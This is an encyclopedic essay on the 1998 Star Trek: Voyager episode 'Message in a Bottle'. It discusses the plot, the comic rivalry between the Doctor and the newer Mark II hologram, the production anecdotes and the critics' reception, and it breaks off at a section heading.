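# "Message in a Bottle": Star Trek: Voyager's two rival holographic doctors

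## The episode and the Doctor's position before it

"Message in a Bottle" is the fourteenth episode of the fourth season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science-fiction series set in the 24th century. UPN first broadcast it on 21 January 1998. Rick Williams wrote the story, Lisa Klink wrote the teleplay, and Nancy Malone directed. The episode follows a holographic doctor who has spent four years in a job his designers meant him to do for a few weeks. He crosses the galaxy as a signal, arrives on a warship that enemies have just seized, and has to work with the newer program that has superseded his model. Robert Picardo, a regular cast member, plays the older hologram, and Andy Dick, then best known for the situation comedy *NewsRadio*, plays the newer one. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-run *Star Trek* encyclopedia, the episode drew an audience of 4.2 million homes, a 7% share of those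 watching television at the time.

### A stranded ship and its emergency doctor

The USS Voyager belongs to Starfleet, the exploratory and military service of the Federation, a union of worlds that includes Earth. In the first episode, "Caretaker", an alien force drags the ship out of the Alpha Quadrant, the quarter of the galaxy that contains Earth, and leaves it in the Delta Quadrant. Captain Kathryn Janeway begins the journey back, which will take decades, with a crew of her own officers and Maquis, rebels she has had to take aboard. In the episodes broadcast in early 1998, they still have some 60,000 light-years to go.

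The violent passage into the Delta Quadrant kills Voyager's entire medical staff, including the chief medical officer, so Harry Kim, a young ensign, switches on the Emergency Medical Hologram (EMH). The EMH is a computer program with a projected human body solid enough to hold a scalpel. According to Memory Alpha's *Emergency Medical program*, Starfleet intended it as a stopgap for a sickbay in crisis, to run for at most 1,500 hours, or about two months, until a living replacement arrived. Its designer, Lewis Zimmerman, gave it his own face and temper. He and his team loaded it with more than five million medical procedures and the experience of 47 medical officers. They deliberately left out small talk, which they thought would clutter its memory and slow its work. Voyager's copy is a Mark I, the first model. He has no name, and the crew come to call him the Doctor.

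No scene shows the Doctor being appointed chief medical officer. When the cook, Neelix, proposes him for the post in the second episode, two officers explain why a hologram is unsuitable, and the discussion turns to training field medics. Four episodes later, the Doctor tells a rude crewman that he *is* the chief medical officer and expects to be treated as one. According to Memory Alpha, he must have been promoted between the two episodes. His standing in those weeks is still low. Anyone can turn him on or off, and people talk past him as if he were equipment and often leave sickbay without turning him off. Kes, the young alien woman training as his assistant, raises the matter with Janeway, who gives him partial control over his own activation.

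The Doctor had gained much more by the time of "Message in a Bottle". In the second-season episode "Lifesigns", he falls in love with a patient, the physician Danara Pel, whose mind he has placed in a healthy holographic body while he treats her diseased one. In the third season's "Future's End", he acquires the mobile emitter, a small wearable projector from the 29th century that lets him go anywhere. Until then he could appear only where the ship had holoemitters, the projectors that give a hologram its body. In practice, this meant sickbay and the holodeck, the ship's simulation room. He had also won a place among the crew, with friends, hobbies (opera above all) and some hope of being sent on missions.

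In "The Swarm", early in the third season, the Doctor's program begins to fail because two years of continuous running have fragmented it and everything he has added to himself has filled the memory he needs for medicine. Janeway considers resetting him, which would erase those two years. The crew instead graft part of another hologram onto him at Kes's urging. He survives but seems to have lost most of his memories, until Kes hears him singing a song he learned before the repair.

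### What happens in the episode

Seven of Nine is a human whom Voyager's crew recently separated from the Borg, a collective of cybernetic drones. While extending the range of the ship's sensors, she finds a chain of apparently abandoned alien relay stations that reaches the edge of the Alpha Quadrant. A Starfleet vessel near the far end of the chain will pass out of range in 41 minutes.

Janeway records a greeting and sends it, but her own voice comes back through the static. A second attempt on a wider band also comes back, and Seven concludes that the signal is degrading as it travels along the network. Tom Paris, the pilot, asks whether they can send something stronger. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, thinks a holographic data stream would hold together longer. The crew have no time to write one, but they already have one in the Doctor, the hologram who works in sickbay.

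The engineering is not very plausible. In the comments on Jammer's Reviews' *Message in a Bottle*, one viewer likens it to uploading a whole hard drive because a single e-mail attachment would not send. Another finds it absurd that the captain gives up her only doctor on a long shot. That complaint is fair, since Kes has left the ship and Paris is the only other person aboard with medical training. But the device works well for the Doctor's story because he is now the only one who can go. In the first-season episode "Eye of the Needle", when the crew thought they might get home through a wormhole, he was the last to hear of it and would have had to stay behind because nobody could move his program off the ship.

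Janeway asks the Doctor to go. ReviewBoy's *Message in a Bottle*, a scene-by-scene account by a fan reviewer of the time, counts this as progress, since she could have ordered him or sent him without a word. She tells him that the transmission may destroy him and that getting back will depend on luck. With the ship about to leave sensor range, he agrees.

The Doctor materialises in the sickbay of the USS Prometheus, an experimental warship that can split into three separately armed sections. One crewman lies dead on the floor. Another, badly burned, says that Romulans have taken the ship, then dies. The computer reports 27 Romulans aboard and no Starfleet crew alive. The Romulans are a secretive rival of the Federation but are not at war with it. The Federation is fighting the Dominion, which the Doctor has never heard of. He cannot call for help because the communications system requires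 a security clearance he does not have.

The Romulan commander, Rekar, tests the splitting manoeuvre on a pursuing Starfleet ship and cripples it, but one of his own people is hurt in the exchange. His officer Nevala brings the wounded man to sickbay, where the Doctor is posing as the ship's own EMH. The Doctor treats him, waits for Nevala to leave and activates the real EMH, a Mark II that Starfleet installed six weeks earlier and has never tested in the field. The two immediately argue over which of them is fit for the work before the Mark II grudgingly agrees to help.

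The two holograms plan to flood the ship with an anaesthetic gas called neurozine. The Prometheus has holoemitters on every deck, so both can move about it freely, but they can open the ventilation system only from the bridge. The Mark II is to crawl through a maintenance tube with the gas canisters while the Doctor goes to the bridge, pretends to check the Romulans for a virus and unlocks the controls. Before the Doctor can unlock them, Rekar looks at the Doctor's scanner, sees that he has taken no readings, and seizes him for questioning.

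Rekar and Nevala are preparing to take the Doctor's program apart, one subroutine at a time, when they choke and collapse. The Mark II, despite having no experience, has found another way to stop them, and it is the cleverest move anyone makes in the episode. From the tube, he got into the main computer and simulated a biological contamination on all decks, so the computer opened the vents automatically.

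Neither hologram can fly the ship. Only four people in Starfleet are trained to, and the Doctor has had just two lessons in a simulated shuttlecraft. He manages to bring the Prometheus out of warp, nearly blowing up its engines, and then three Romulan warbirds arrive to take the ship. He tries to impersonate a Romulan over an audio channel, but fails, and they open fire. Three Starfleet ships arrive next and also fire on the Prometheus, because they know only that Romulans have stolen it. The holograms can't correct them because the hijackers have scrambled communications. The Mark II fires a torpedo and hits one of the Starfleet ships. Then, slumping over the helm in despair, he accidentally starts the sequence that separates the Prometheus into three sections. The computer asks for a target, both holograms shout "Romulans!", and the three sections destroy a warbird. The other two warbirds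 withdraw, and armed Starfleet officers beam aboard and find the holograms congratulating each other.

On Voyager, Torres calls Seven rude. Seven keeps the link open by stunning a spokesman for the Hirogen, the aliens who turn out to own the network. Paris, who has to treat heartburn in sickbay, persuades Kim to try to build a substitute doctor, but the attempt fails.

The Doctor returns the same way he left. He tells Janeway that he has spoken to Starfleet headquarters, which had declared Voyager lost fourteen months earlier. Starfleet will inform the crew's families and look for a way to bring the ship home, however many years that takes. It also gave him a message for the crew: "You're no longer alone." Janeway, close to tears, replies that 60,000 light-years seems a little closer today.

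### First contact with home

Before "Message in a Bottle", Voyager had made seven discoveries that connected the Delta and Alpha Quadrants, by Memory Alpha's count, including a stray Cardassian weapon and the descendants of people whom aliens had abducted from Earth. The crew came closest to talking with home in "Eye of the Needle", which *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2020) dates to 20 February 1995. They reached a Romulan scientist through a wormhole and gave him letters for their families, but then learned that he was living twenty years in the past. He died before he was due to pass the letters on. In "Future's End", the ship returned to Earth, but in 1996.

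For this reason the critic Keith R.A. DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2020), calls "Message in a Bottle" the ship's first *contemporary* contact with the Alpha Quadrant. It was the first time that people at home in the crew's own time both heard from Voyager and answered. The script draws on the earlier disappointments when Chakotay, the first officer, tells Janeway that it is probably a mistake to get their hopes up. He then admits that he has just finished a letter to his cousin in Ohio.

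A reviewer for TrekToday thought the series badly needed a development like this. She could not see why crew members had not been leaving the ship at every friendly planet, since there was no sign that the voyage would ever get shorter. Voyager ended the episode no nearer to Earth, but somebody now knew where it was. Picardo later said that the ending "kind of changed the tone of our journey". He expected the Doctor's part in it to matter again when the series finally brought the ship home, but it did not.

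Voyager and Starfleet did not have regular contact for almost two more years. "Pathfinder", in which a Starfleet engineer on Earth becomes obsessed with reaching the ship, aired on 1 December 1999, according to *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2021). By "Life Line", later in the same season, Starfleet could send Voyager a bundle of data about every 32 days, and the ship had seventeen hours to reply. The Doctor used one of those windows to have himself transmitted home again, this time to treat a dying Zimmerman, according to the *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* of "Life Line" (2021).

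The production first shot the final scene of "Message in a Bottle" in the ship's mess hall with the entire crew present, then discarded that version and filmed the scene again in sickbay. "It was too much," Picardo explained in an interview that TrekCore reproduces; the producers felt that it had come out like *The Waltons*, the sentimental family drama of the 1970s. In the new version, only Janeway, Chakotay and the security chief, Tuvok, hear the news. Picardo admired the result, particularly Kate Mulgrew's performance as Janeway. But the scene leaves out the rest of the crew's reaction, and Jammer, the reviewer behind Jammer's Reviews, made a similar complaint that two minutes at the end were not enough for an event the series had been promising for more than three years. The Doctor's conversation with headquarters takes place off screen.

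Jammer blamed the comedy for crowding out the drama. DeCandido, who gave the episode nine out of ten, thinks the two bickering doctors are the best thing in it, and critics still disagree about whether their scenes make a serious point or are simply very good farce. The holograms themselves argue over whether the newer program is the better one. Their adventure does not settle the argument, because the Doctor supplies the nerve and the Mark II supplies the trick that saves them both. Rekar cannot believe that a projection would act without an operator. He is plainly wrong, but it is harder to say what the two holograms are if they are not tools, and whether the answer has to be the same for a program that has lived four years and one that has lived six weeks.

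## The older model against the newer one

The Mark II starts up with the older model's greeting, a request to state the nature of the medical emergency, then sees the Doctor and asks what the hell he is doing in the Mark II's sickbay. He soon recognizes the Doctor as the Mark I, "the inferior program", and the Doctor repeats "inferior" in disbelief. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices that reproduces much of the script, the Mark II's reasons are the Doctor's beady eyes and terrible bedside manner, neither of which has much to do with his ability to treat injuries.

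### The quarrel in sickbay

The Mark II finds a better argument when he hears that the Doctor has been active for four years on a ship on the far side of the galaxy. He decides that the Doctor is delusional and tells him, "your program's degrading after being active so long". This is a reasonable suspicion about Mark Is in general, because four years is more than twenty times what the designers allowed for. Memory Alpha connects the claim with "The Swarm" (1996), where overuse did damage the Doctor's memory.

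The Mark II has run no test and cannot know that the crew have already repaired this particular program. His accusation is also very hard to answer, because little that a delusional program says in its own defence can be trusted. The Doctor replies that he is in perfect health, without mentioning the time he forgot most of his life, and that he was saving Voyager when the Mark II was only "a gleam in your programmer's eye". This boast proves nothing about his memory, but it ends the argument. The Mark II pauses, turns to the wounded Romulan and asks for a thrombic modulator.

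The Doctor picks up the wrong instrument. In the first episode of the series, Harry Kim handed him the wrong scanner and got scolded for it, so Memory Alpha treats the moment as a reversal. *Mark Watches 'Voyager': S04E14* counts the improved medical devices among the details that show how much has changed in four years. The Doctor's mistake is the best evidence the Mark II gets against him, because it happens during the work itself. But someone could correct it in an afternoon by showing him the new instruments. The mistake shows that he is out of date, which is a separate complaint from the one about degradation.

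His ignorance of the Dominion may not be the same kind of gap. Starfleet first met the Dominion some months before Voyager disappeared, according to Memory Alpha, so perhaps nobody loaded the news into a program meant for emergencies. In that case, a new Mark I would have been just as puzzled.

TV Tropes complains that, apart from a new uniform and some new gadgets in sickbay, the audience mostly has to take the newer program's word that he is better. The ship's holoemitters work equally well for the Doctor. One improvement that is certainly the newer program's own is the ability to switch himself off, which the Doctor lacked when he first came into service. On learning that Romulans have the ship, he wants to do so and wait for rescue. The older model has the better professional ethics. The newer one is reluctant to treat an enemy soldier, while the Doctor has just assured Nevala that he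 treats friend and enemy alike, and he meant it, although he was lying to her about nearly everything else.

Blaming all this on the Mark II's design would be unfair, because the program is only six weeks old. When the Mark II protests that he is a doctor and not a commando, the Doctor tells him it is time he became a little of both, and lists his own experience: Borg space, time travel, alien invasions and an outbreak of giant viruses. He adds that he has had sexual relations, having made an addition to his program, and the Mark II asks whether he might download a copy. The Doctor says they will see. The joke points to a weakness in the Doctor's case. Nobody in the episode tries to copy his more useful experience, but if all four years of it could be copied to another program, the Mark II's disadvantage would last only as long as the download.

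Both doctors contribute to the mission. The Mark II knows that the Prometheus can cruise at warp 9.9, faster than anything else in Starfleet, so no friendly ship can catch it on its way to Romulan space. The Doctor could not have known this, and it rules out the Mark II's own idea of waiting for rescue. The Doctor has the courage to fight and a plan. But he forgets to fake his scanner readings, and the inexperienced Mark II has to save him with the simulated contamination.

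A commenter on the m0vie blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Message in a Bottle* (2017) describes the pair as experience against sophistication, and compares them with two alien soldiers in "One Little Ship", a *Deep Space Nine* episode broadcast a few weeks later. In that episode, the veteran gives good advice, the commander from a newer-bred generation ignores it, and they lose the ship they have captured. The contrast in "Message in a Bottle" is less tidy and more interesting. The Doctor says that thinking on your feet is the first thing you learn in the real world, but the Mark II manages it within hours of meeting him, which suggests that it doesn't take four years to learn.

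### Kim's substitute doctor

Back on Voyager, Paris and Kim try to replace the Doctor. Kim creates the body without trouble, and Paris knocks on its forehead and wonders aloud whether they should give it more hair. Kim then loads the medical texts, and the hologram begins to recite *Gray's Anatomy*, the standard anatomy textbook, from the first chapter. It continues when Paris tells it to shut up, then crashes under the load. Kim copies the book onto a handheld reader, gives it to Paris and tells him to start reading.

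The Doctor's program also contains *Gray's Anatomy*, one of its two thousand reference works according to Memory Alpha. Kim's copy therefore has the Doctor's face and one of his books, but lacks the ability to use it to treat a man with a stomach ache. The scene shows only that one ensign cannot build in an afternoon what took Starfleet's best holographic engineers years. It does not show that the Doctor is irreplaceable in general, because while Kim is failing, the newer model, a working replacement, is carrying canisters of gas through the Prometheus.

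DeCandido says the subplot "can charitably be called filler" and exists to give the rest of the cast something to do. It also fits badly with other episodes. TV Tropes notes that in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a ship's computer created a thinking hologram of Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, from one badly worded command. A season after this failure, in "Nothing Human", Kim helps create a convincing hologram of an alien specialist with little difficulty. Memory Alpha suggests that building on an existing personality may be easier than making one from nothing. This explanation is reasonable, but no character gives it.

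The subplot is filler in terms of plot, since cutting it would change nothing on the Prometheus. But it is the only part of the episode in which anyone feels the Doctor's absence, and TV Tropes treats it as proof of how reckless Janeway was to risk him. It is weak because his absence does so little harm. Three people have heartburn from Neelix's chili and will get over it. If Paris had faced even one patient he could not treat, the joke would have become a real test of what the ship had given up.

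### Zimmerman and his successors

Starfleet was already looking for another kind of holographic doctor before the Mark II appeared on screen. In "Doctor Bashir, I Presume" (1997), an episode of *Deep Space Nine*, Zimmerman visits the station to design a Long-term Medical Hologram, a full-time physician for postings where living space or life support is scarce. He wants to model it on Julian Bashir, the station's human doctor. According to Memory Alpha, Zimmerman switches on a Mark I to supply data for the new program. When the Mark I hears him order the transfer, he worries that he will be replaced, but Zimmerman says the program will only supplement him. The Mark I then complains that the new hologram doesn't look old enough to be a doctor.

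Zimmerman eventually drops Bashir as his template. The Mark I need not have failed in this story, since the new hologram is for a different job. The Doctor was already doing that job at the other end of the galaxy, though his designer didn't know it. The specification assumed a doctor who would never need to leave sickbay.

"Life Line" (2000) is much harsher. Picardo devised the story with John Bruno and plays both the Doctor and the dying Zimmerman, whom the Doctor travels home to treat. The Doctor's program is too large for the data stream, so Seven removes his singing, painting and chess. According to *Life Line*, ReviewBoy's nearly word-for-word account of the episode, the Doctor begs her to leave him something because he doesn't want to look like "every other E.M.H. on the block".

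Zimmerman sees the Doctor only as a Mark I and says he is not in the mood for nostalgia. He calls him obsolete, extinct and yesterday's news. The Doctor asks whether Starfleet has retired his program. Zimmerman answers that Starfleet has instead reconfigured the Mark Is to scrub plasma conduits on waste transfer barges.

Zimmerman sees no point in trying an older model, because the Mark III, the Mark IV and the best living doctors in Starfleet have all examined him and none could help. He assumes that newer models always know more medicine. But the Doctor's treatment combines Borg methods of regenerating tissue with what he learned from the phage, a wasting disease of the Delta Quadrant, and he thinks Starfleet's physicians would need months to understand it. Although he didn't know the instruments on the Prometheus, here he knows newer medicine than the later models do.

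Deanna Troi, the counsellor from *The Next Generation*, asks the Doctor to imagine that his program is badly damaged and that only an engineer from a hundred years ago can repair it. He admits it would give him pause. She then asks Zimmerman to imagine wanting to save a future Mark 12 that considers him out of date, and he reluctantly sees the point. Her comparison is fair to both men. Zimmerman's caution is reasonable as a first reaction, but it does not excuse his refusal to read the Doctor's research.

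Age is not his real objection, since he listens to his assistant, Haley, a hologram who has been running for nine years, longer than any Mark I. He once cut short a lecture on Vulcan and came back to save her when her program became unstable.

Later the Doctor's own program starts to fail, and Zimmerman at first refuses to repair it. He says that if Voyager needs a doctor, he will send a Mark IV. This is a far better test of replaceability than Kim's, because the substitute exists and works. The Doctor's friends turn down the offer because they want *him* back. Zimmerman gives in and repairs the program, adding some new subroutines, which the Doctor refuses because he likes himself as he is. Zimmerman finally accepts the treatment and begins to recover.

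The m0vie blog (2018) connects the episode with the series' position in its sixth season, when *Voyager* was nearing its end and had lower ratings and less favorable reviews than *The Next Generation*. Zimmerman, a pioneer when the ship left, has become a bitter old man. The parallel is neat, but it doesn't depend on the writers having intended it.

### Why Starfleet withdrew the Mark I

In "Life Line", Troi says the Mark I "failed to meet Starfleet's expectations". Reginald Barclay, the engineer who brought the Doctor to the station, says Zimmerman locked himself in his laboratory for two years trying to repair "the defects", then gave up and built the Mark II from scratch. Neither says what the defects were, and the episode never names a patient whom a Mark I harmed or a diagnosis that one missed. The memory problem from "The Swarm" would be an obvious candidate, but nobody mentions it,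 and it would hardly matter in a program that was supposed to run for two months.

The nicknames that Zimmerman says people gave his creations, "Emergency Medical Hotheads" and "Extremely Marginal Housecalls", are more specific. The first is plainly about temper, while the second might be about the quality of the care or just a joke that fitted the initials. Memory Alpha concludes that the arrogant, irritable manner was a key reason for the withdrawal, and says that Zimmerman designed the later models to be more courteous. If so, he had little success with the Mark II, whom Jammer describes as having new capabilities and "the same overactive ego".

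Zimmerman's embarrassment followed Starfleet's rejection of the Mark I, so it doesn't explain the withdrawal. He tried to have the whole series decommissioned to save face, but Starfleet overruled him and put them on the barges. *EMH 2*, a mirrored Memory Alpha page, records his complaint that 675 of them are out there "scrubbing plasma conduits, all with my face". In *Mark Watches 'Voyager': S06E24*, Mark calls the episode a story about shame and embarrassment, which is right about Zimmerman. His shame explains his cruelty to the Doctor and the later models' different faces. Judging by the dialogue, Starfleet most likely withdrew the Mark I because of its manner. Failure as a doctor is a possible reason, but an unsupported one.

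DeCandido finds the punishment idiotic. He argues that Starfleet must have simpler machines for cleaning pipes, and that giving the work to something with a personality makes no moral sense. ReviewBoy compares it to putting a jet engine in a 1962 Ford. They are right about the engineering, but the barges make Zimmerman's complaint powerful. He had dreamed of hundreds of holograms saving lives across the quadrant, and instead hundreds of copies of himself were cleaning pipes.

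He also tells the Doctor that he would be on a barge too if he had not been lost. The Doctor was as rude as the other Mark Is in his first weeks, and he improved because Voyager had no other doctor and could not send him back. Long service alone would not have improved him. In "Equinox" (1999), Voyager meets another stranded Starfleet ship, whose crew have deleted their own Mark I's ethical subroutines so that he will do things a doctor should refuse to do.

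The series returns to the rejected Mark I holograms at the end of "Author, Author" (2001). The Doctor has written *Photons Be Free*, a holonovel (a story that the user plays through on a holodeck) about the mistreatment of a holographic doctor, and has won an artist's rights over it. In the last scene, rows of Mark I holograms with his face dig dilithium, the crystal that starship engines depend on, at a mine in the Alpha Quadrant. They began with the same medical training as the Doctor but are not asked to use it there. One recommends the holonovel to another and calls it "provocative".

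## Two vain machines: whether the comedy is more than farce

The miners of "Author, Author" are a grim end to a rivalry that "Message in a Bottle" treats almost entirely as comedy. Robert Picardo was nervous because the writers meant three of the five acts to be funny, and in his opinion "Star Trek has never been known for its comedy". According to Memory Alpha's *Message in a Bottle (episode)*, he regularly phoned Brannon Braga, a senior writer on the series, with suggestions, and Braga accepted all six jokes he offered for this episode.

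### Simulated necks

The joke Picardo was proudest of came from his objection to a line in the script. The Doctor is at the helm of the Prometheus, with the Mark II leaning over his shoulder, and says, "Stop breathing down my neck." Picardo pointed out to Braga that holograms don't breathe, and Braga replied that it was just a human expression. "It still troubled me," Picardo recalled, so he proposed two more lines. The Mark II objects that his breathing is merely a simulation, and the Doctor answers, "So is my neck. Stop it anyway!"

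In *The Next Generation*, the android Data often gets laughs by failing to understand an idiom. The Mark II understands "breathing down my neck" perfectly well and is being obtuse to score a point. He is right that his breath isn't real, and the Doctor would look like the less well-informed program if he denied it. Instead, the Doctor concedes that his neck isn't real either. That should leave him nothing to complain about, but he is still annoyed, because a hologram can crowd a colleague without breathing. Two human officers couldn't have this argument, but anyone who has shared a desk would recognize the irritation behind it.

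Picardo said it sounded like "what holograms bicker about", and compared it to the one-upmanship in the sitcom *Frasier* between the title character and his brother Niles, both snobbish psychiatrists. A review in *USA Today* made the same comparison, which he took as about the highest compliment the two actors could have received. The comparison fits better than most because the holograms have the same designer, which makes them something like brothers. DeCandido remarks that the new one still has Zimmerman's "charming personality". Like Frasier and Niles, each complains of faults he has himself. When the Mark II sneers at the idea of retaking the ship, the Doctor asks him to remember which of them has the terrible bedside manner. The Mark II replies that the Doctor isn't his patient, which the Doctor calls his first bit of good news.

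### The addition

The Mark II begins the boasting by saying that he, unlike the Doctor, is not condemned to a sickbay. Almost any other Mark I would be confined to one, but the Doctor has a mobile emitter. He tells the Mark II about it, then boasts of socializing with the crew, fraternizing with aliens, and having sex.

The Doctor's list is worthless as evidence that he is the better doctor, and each item is further from medicine than the last. It works because the Mark II has been treating their rivalry as a matter of specifications, and the Doctor has just named one that the newer model lacks. The Mark II stops sneering, since he can hardly go on calling the older program inferior while asking for a copy of part of it. The Doctor doesn't agree at once, which also gives him some leverage over a partner who has been trying to get out of the mission.

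Picardo suspected that Braga had stolen the sex jokes from his own act. For a couple of years he had been doing ten minutes at fan conventions on whether the holographic doctor was anatomically correct. The line does sound like a convention joke, and it is a little unkind to the Doctor's past. During the season, someone told Picardo that it referred to Danara Pel, the patient the Doctor loved in "Lifesigns". Here she is an unnamed entry in a list of accomplishments that the Doctor recites to impress someone he met that day. The boast is unattractive but believable, because he has picked up the human habit of bragging along with the experiences he brags about.

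### At the controls

Much of the rest is physical comedy. The Mark II, sent into the maintenance tube with three canisters of gas, tries to climb in feet first with his arms full, until the Doctor takes the canisters and tells him that "traditionally, one crawls in headfirst". In an earlier shot, the Mark II switches himself off and the Doctor walks into his place. When the Doctor switches him on again, he reappears in the background. Mitch Suskin, the visual effects supervisor, told *Cinefantastique* that Dick dropped out of the frame and ran round behind.

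On the bridge, the Doctor fails to live up to his boasts. While he hunts for something he recognizes on the helm, the Mark II mocks him as "the Voice of Experience" and reminds him that this is neither a shuttle nor a holodeck. The Doctor forbids him to touch a button because it might be the self-destruct. When another system fails, the Mark II announces that the secondary gyrodyne relays in the propulsion field intermatrix have depolarized. The Doctor demands that he say it in English, and the Mark II protests that he is only reading it aloud. He has no idea what the sentence means, though Starfleet officers speak such sentences every week and always know what to do next.

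Dick was in much the same position. He was a friend of Braga's but not a regular viewer, and he prepared by watching a few episodes. He was used to improvising, but as he says in an interview that the m0vie blog quotes, "You can't improvise the names of phaser guns." He stuck his lines on notes around the consoles but couldn't read them because he played the part without his glasses. He remembers crying and saying he couldn't do it. Nancy Malone, the director, recalled that he had never done drama, had "a load of difficult dialogue" and had to fight his nerves. Dick credited Picardo with calming him down and getting him through the jargon. His trouble may have helped his performance, since the part called for someone to panic at a console full of unfamiliar terms.

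The neatest joke on the bridge is the Doctor's attempt to pass for a Romulan. Three warbirds arrive, and one of their commanders wants to speak to Rekar. The Doctor puts on a deep voice and says that the viewscreen is broken because of some trouble with Starfleet commandos. When the commander tells him to identify himself, he looks desperately at the Mark II, who whispers, "You first," and the Doctor says, "You first." He has disputed nearly everything the Mark II has told him, but he repeats this remark without stopping to think, when he needed to.

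Earlier he easily fooled Nevala. ReviewBoy noticed that around her his voice goes flat and soothing, like that of an EMH who has never left sickbay. He can still impersonate the program he used to be, and this is the only part of the adventure in which he has to hide his vanity.

Michelle Erica Green, who reviewed the episode for TrekToday, wavered between amusement and annoyance at the holograms' struggles on the bridge. She had seen officers run ships almost single-handed by voice command, and had never seen anyone destroy a Federation starship by pressing a button. She also wondered why a program couldn't deal directly with the ship's computer. The plot supports her more than she claims, since the Mark II has just got into that computer to fake a contamination, and the Prometheus will soon destroy a warbird after a guessed attack pattern and one shouted word. But in TrekToday's *Retro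 Review*, her second look at the episode, Green also gives the best defence of the scene, which is that two people shouting instructions at each other are more fun to watch than two people concentrating.

### "The End"

Self-regard keeps the two holograms apart for most of the episode. After gassing the Romulans, the Mark II acts out how he did it, in the third person and with gestures, as the tale of a hero trapped alone in a tube while "his smug comrade" is in enemy hands. He is describing the comrade's dumbfounded look when the Doctor shouts "The End!" and advises him to keep a personal log, because "why bore others needlessly?" The Doctor had done the same thing in sickbay, where he recited his own adventures to the Mark II unasked.

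When the warbird explodes, the Mark II starts up again in the same style: two holograms alone, Romulans on one side, Starfleet on the other, "alarms beeping everywhere". This time the Doctor joins in. He praises the Mark II as "newborn but filled with courage", and the Mark II praises him as "armed with years of experience". Each is praising what he mocked in sickbay, where the Mark II treated the Doctor's years of service as a symptom of decay and the Doctor dismissed the Mark II as a gleam in his programmer's eye.

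Neither doctor has become more modest, but each now includes the other in his boasting. Even their shared boast is inaccurate, since they won because the Mark II leaned on the wrong panel, and they had set off some of the alarms themselves.

Green thinks they bond through "mutual pride at not being limited by humanoid constraints", which is half right. They are proud of being holograms, but any human officer would also want to be praised for courage and experience. TV Tropes attributes the speech's last words, "The End", to the Doctor and treats them as a deliberate echo, since he had used them earlier to silence his partner. ReviewBoy attributes them to the Mark II, which would mean he has turned the Doctor's put-down into a flourish. The joke works either way. A moment later there is more beeping, and two armed officers appear.

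The best argument that the comedy is more than farce is the Doctor's restraint after Dick has left the screen. Back on Voyager, he has a true story of heroism to tell and three senior officers waiting to hear it. He begins by saying that he did it, then covers the whole battle in a sentence or two, mentions that a fellow EMH helped him, and goes on to what headquarters said. ReviewBoy thought the Doctor was plainly dying to tell it all. Characters in farce don't usually learn when to stop talking, but the Doctor does, at least for one scene, and he shares the credit without the Mark II there to insist on it.

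### What the critics made of it

Most reviewers liked the episode. Memory Alpha records three stars out of four from *Cinefantastique*, four out of five from *Star Trek Monthly* and ten out of ten from the unauthorized guide *Delta Quadrant*. ReviewBoy thought it might be the funniest hour of *Star Trek* he had seen. DeCandido gave it nine out of ten without claiming that the jokes carry a message. For him the substance of the episode is two snarky doctors saving a ship, "and it's glorious". He finds Judson Scott terrible as Rekar and the scenes on Voyager weak, but neither lowers his score much because he thinks every moment the two holograms share is funny. Some viewers now avoid the episode because of Dick's later conduct, including a commenter under DeCandido's review who skipped it when he rewatched the series.

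Mark Oshiro of *Mark Watches* sees more in the double act than DeCandido does. In Oshiro's view, the script first contrasts the two programs and then draws them together, and the most rewarding thing in it, apart from the ending, is that the Doctor teaches the Mark II to take risks. Oshiro compares this with the episode's other quarrel, in which Torres tells Seven that she is rude and never says "please" or "thank you". The comparison is a good one, but Oshiro makes the roles too tidy, because the Doctor needs the same lesson in manners as Seven. When he orders the Mark II to show him a plan of the ventilation system, the Mark II stares at him until he rolls his eyes and says "please". Oshiro also enjoys the irony when Paris, as Kim builds the substitute, asks for a more pleasant doctor without knowing that Starfleet has already made a new one who is no nicer.

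Jammer gave the episode three stars and called that a marginal recommendation. He thought the pairing had the most all-out comic energy *Voyager* had shown in a very long time. But he preferred the Doctor's sparring with Barclay in "Projections", and found the self-congratulation tiring towards the end. He objected that an "utterly inconsequential" action plot takes up the time that contact with home deserved. Nobody on Voyager talks about what the contact will mean for the ship, or wonders how their families will take the news.

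Jammer overstates this slightly, because Janeway and Chakotay do confess to each other that they have been writing letters. A commenter on his site also points out that later episodes took up nearly everything he found missing. Still, viewers in January 1998 had only this episode, and he is right that it shows little feeling. Time for more could have come from the several scenes about heartburn and the failed substitute, which Jammer himself suspects are filler, rather than from the two holograms' scenes. Green, looking back, blames the producers more than the script. She and her friends had assumed that the writers had a plan for what contact would change, and she finds the episode "less of a delight to watch now" because so little came of it.

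Darren Mooney, who writes the m0vie blog, has the most serious complaint. On the Prometheus, the Doctor first finds a corpse and a dying man, and the Romulans discuss having killed everyone aboard. Then Andy Dick appears and the banter begins. Mooney could have accepted a sharp turn from horror to slapstick, but he objects that the script keeps returning to the killing between jokes. He compares it with "One Little Ship", another comedy about a hijacked prototype, whose writers cut a scene in which the hijackers execute crew members. He still likes much of the dialogue and finds the hologram jokes "endearingly goofy".

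One of his readers answers that good comedies often have dark elements, and names *The Ladykillers* and *Dr. Strangelove*. But the deaths in those films are part of the joke, while the deaths in "Message in a Bottle" mainly serve to clear the ship so that two incompetents have to fly it. Mooney exaggerates when he says that bodies litter the set, since only two appear on screen. Even so, the Mark II, whose program can identify every member of that crew, learns that they are all dead and says nothing about them.

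Mooney's other example is harder to excuse. While trying to restart the engines, the Mark II drains the holoemitters by mistake and the Doctor begins to fade. The Mark II apologizes and takes the power from life support instead, saying, "We don't need that." The joke follows from the one about breathing, since the two holograms only simulate breath and don't need air. But the Romulans they have gassed are lying unconscious all over the ship. Mooney infers that a lot of them died or suffered brain damage, and a commenter on Jammer's site also found the line disturbing.

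The script doesn't say that anyone suffocated, and a large ship presumably holds enough air for a short battle. The remark is still a problem because both characters are doctors. Callousness is in character for the Mark II, who wanted to abandon the wounded Romulan in sickbay. The Doctor refused to leave that patient, yet he lets the remark pass. One line of protest from him would have kept the joke and reminded the audience that he was still a doctor.

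## Tool or person: what the two holograms are

Minutes before the gas knocks him out, Rekar catches the Doctor tampering with the environmental controls. Because the Doctor is a hologram, Rekar assumes that somebody told it to do this, who might be a Starfleet officer the Romulans missed or a traitor among his own men. He calls the Doctor "nothing but a computer-generated projection" and demands a name, and the Doctor asks whether paranoia is a way of life for him.

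### Rekar's suspect

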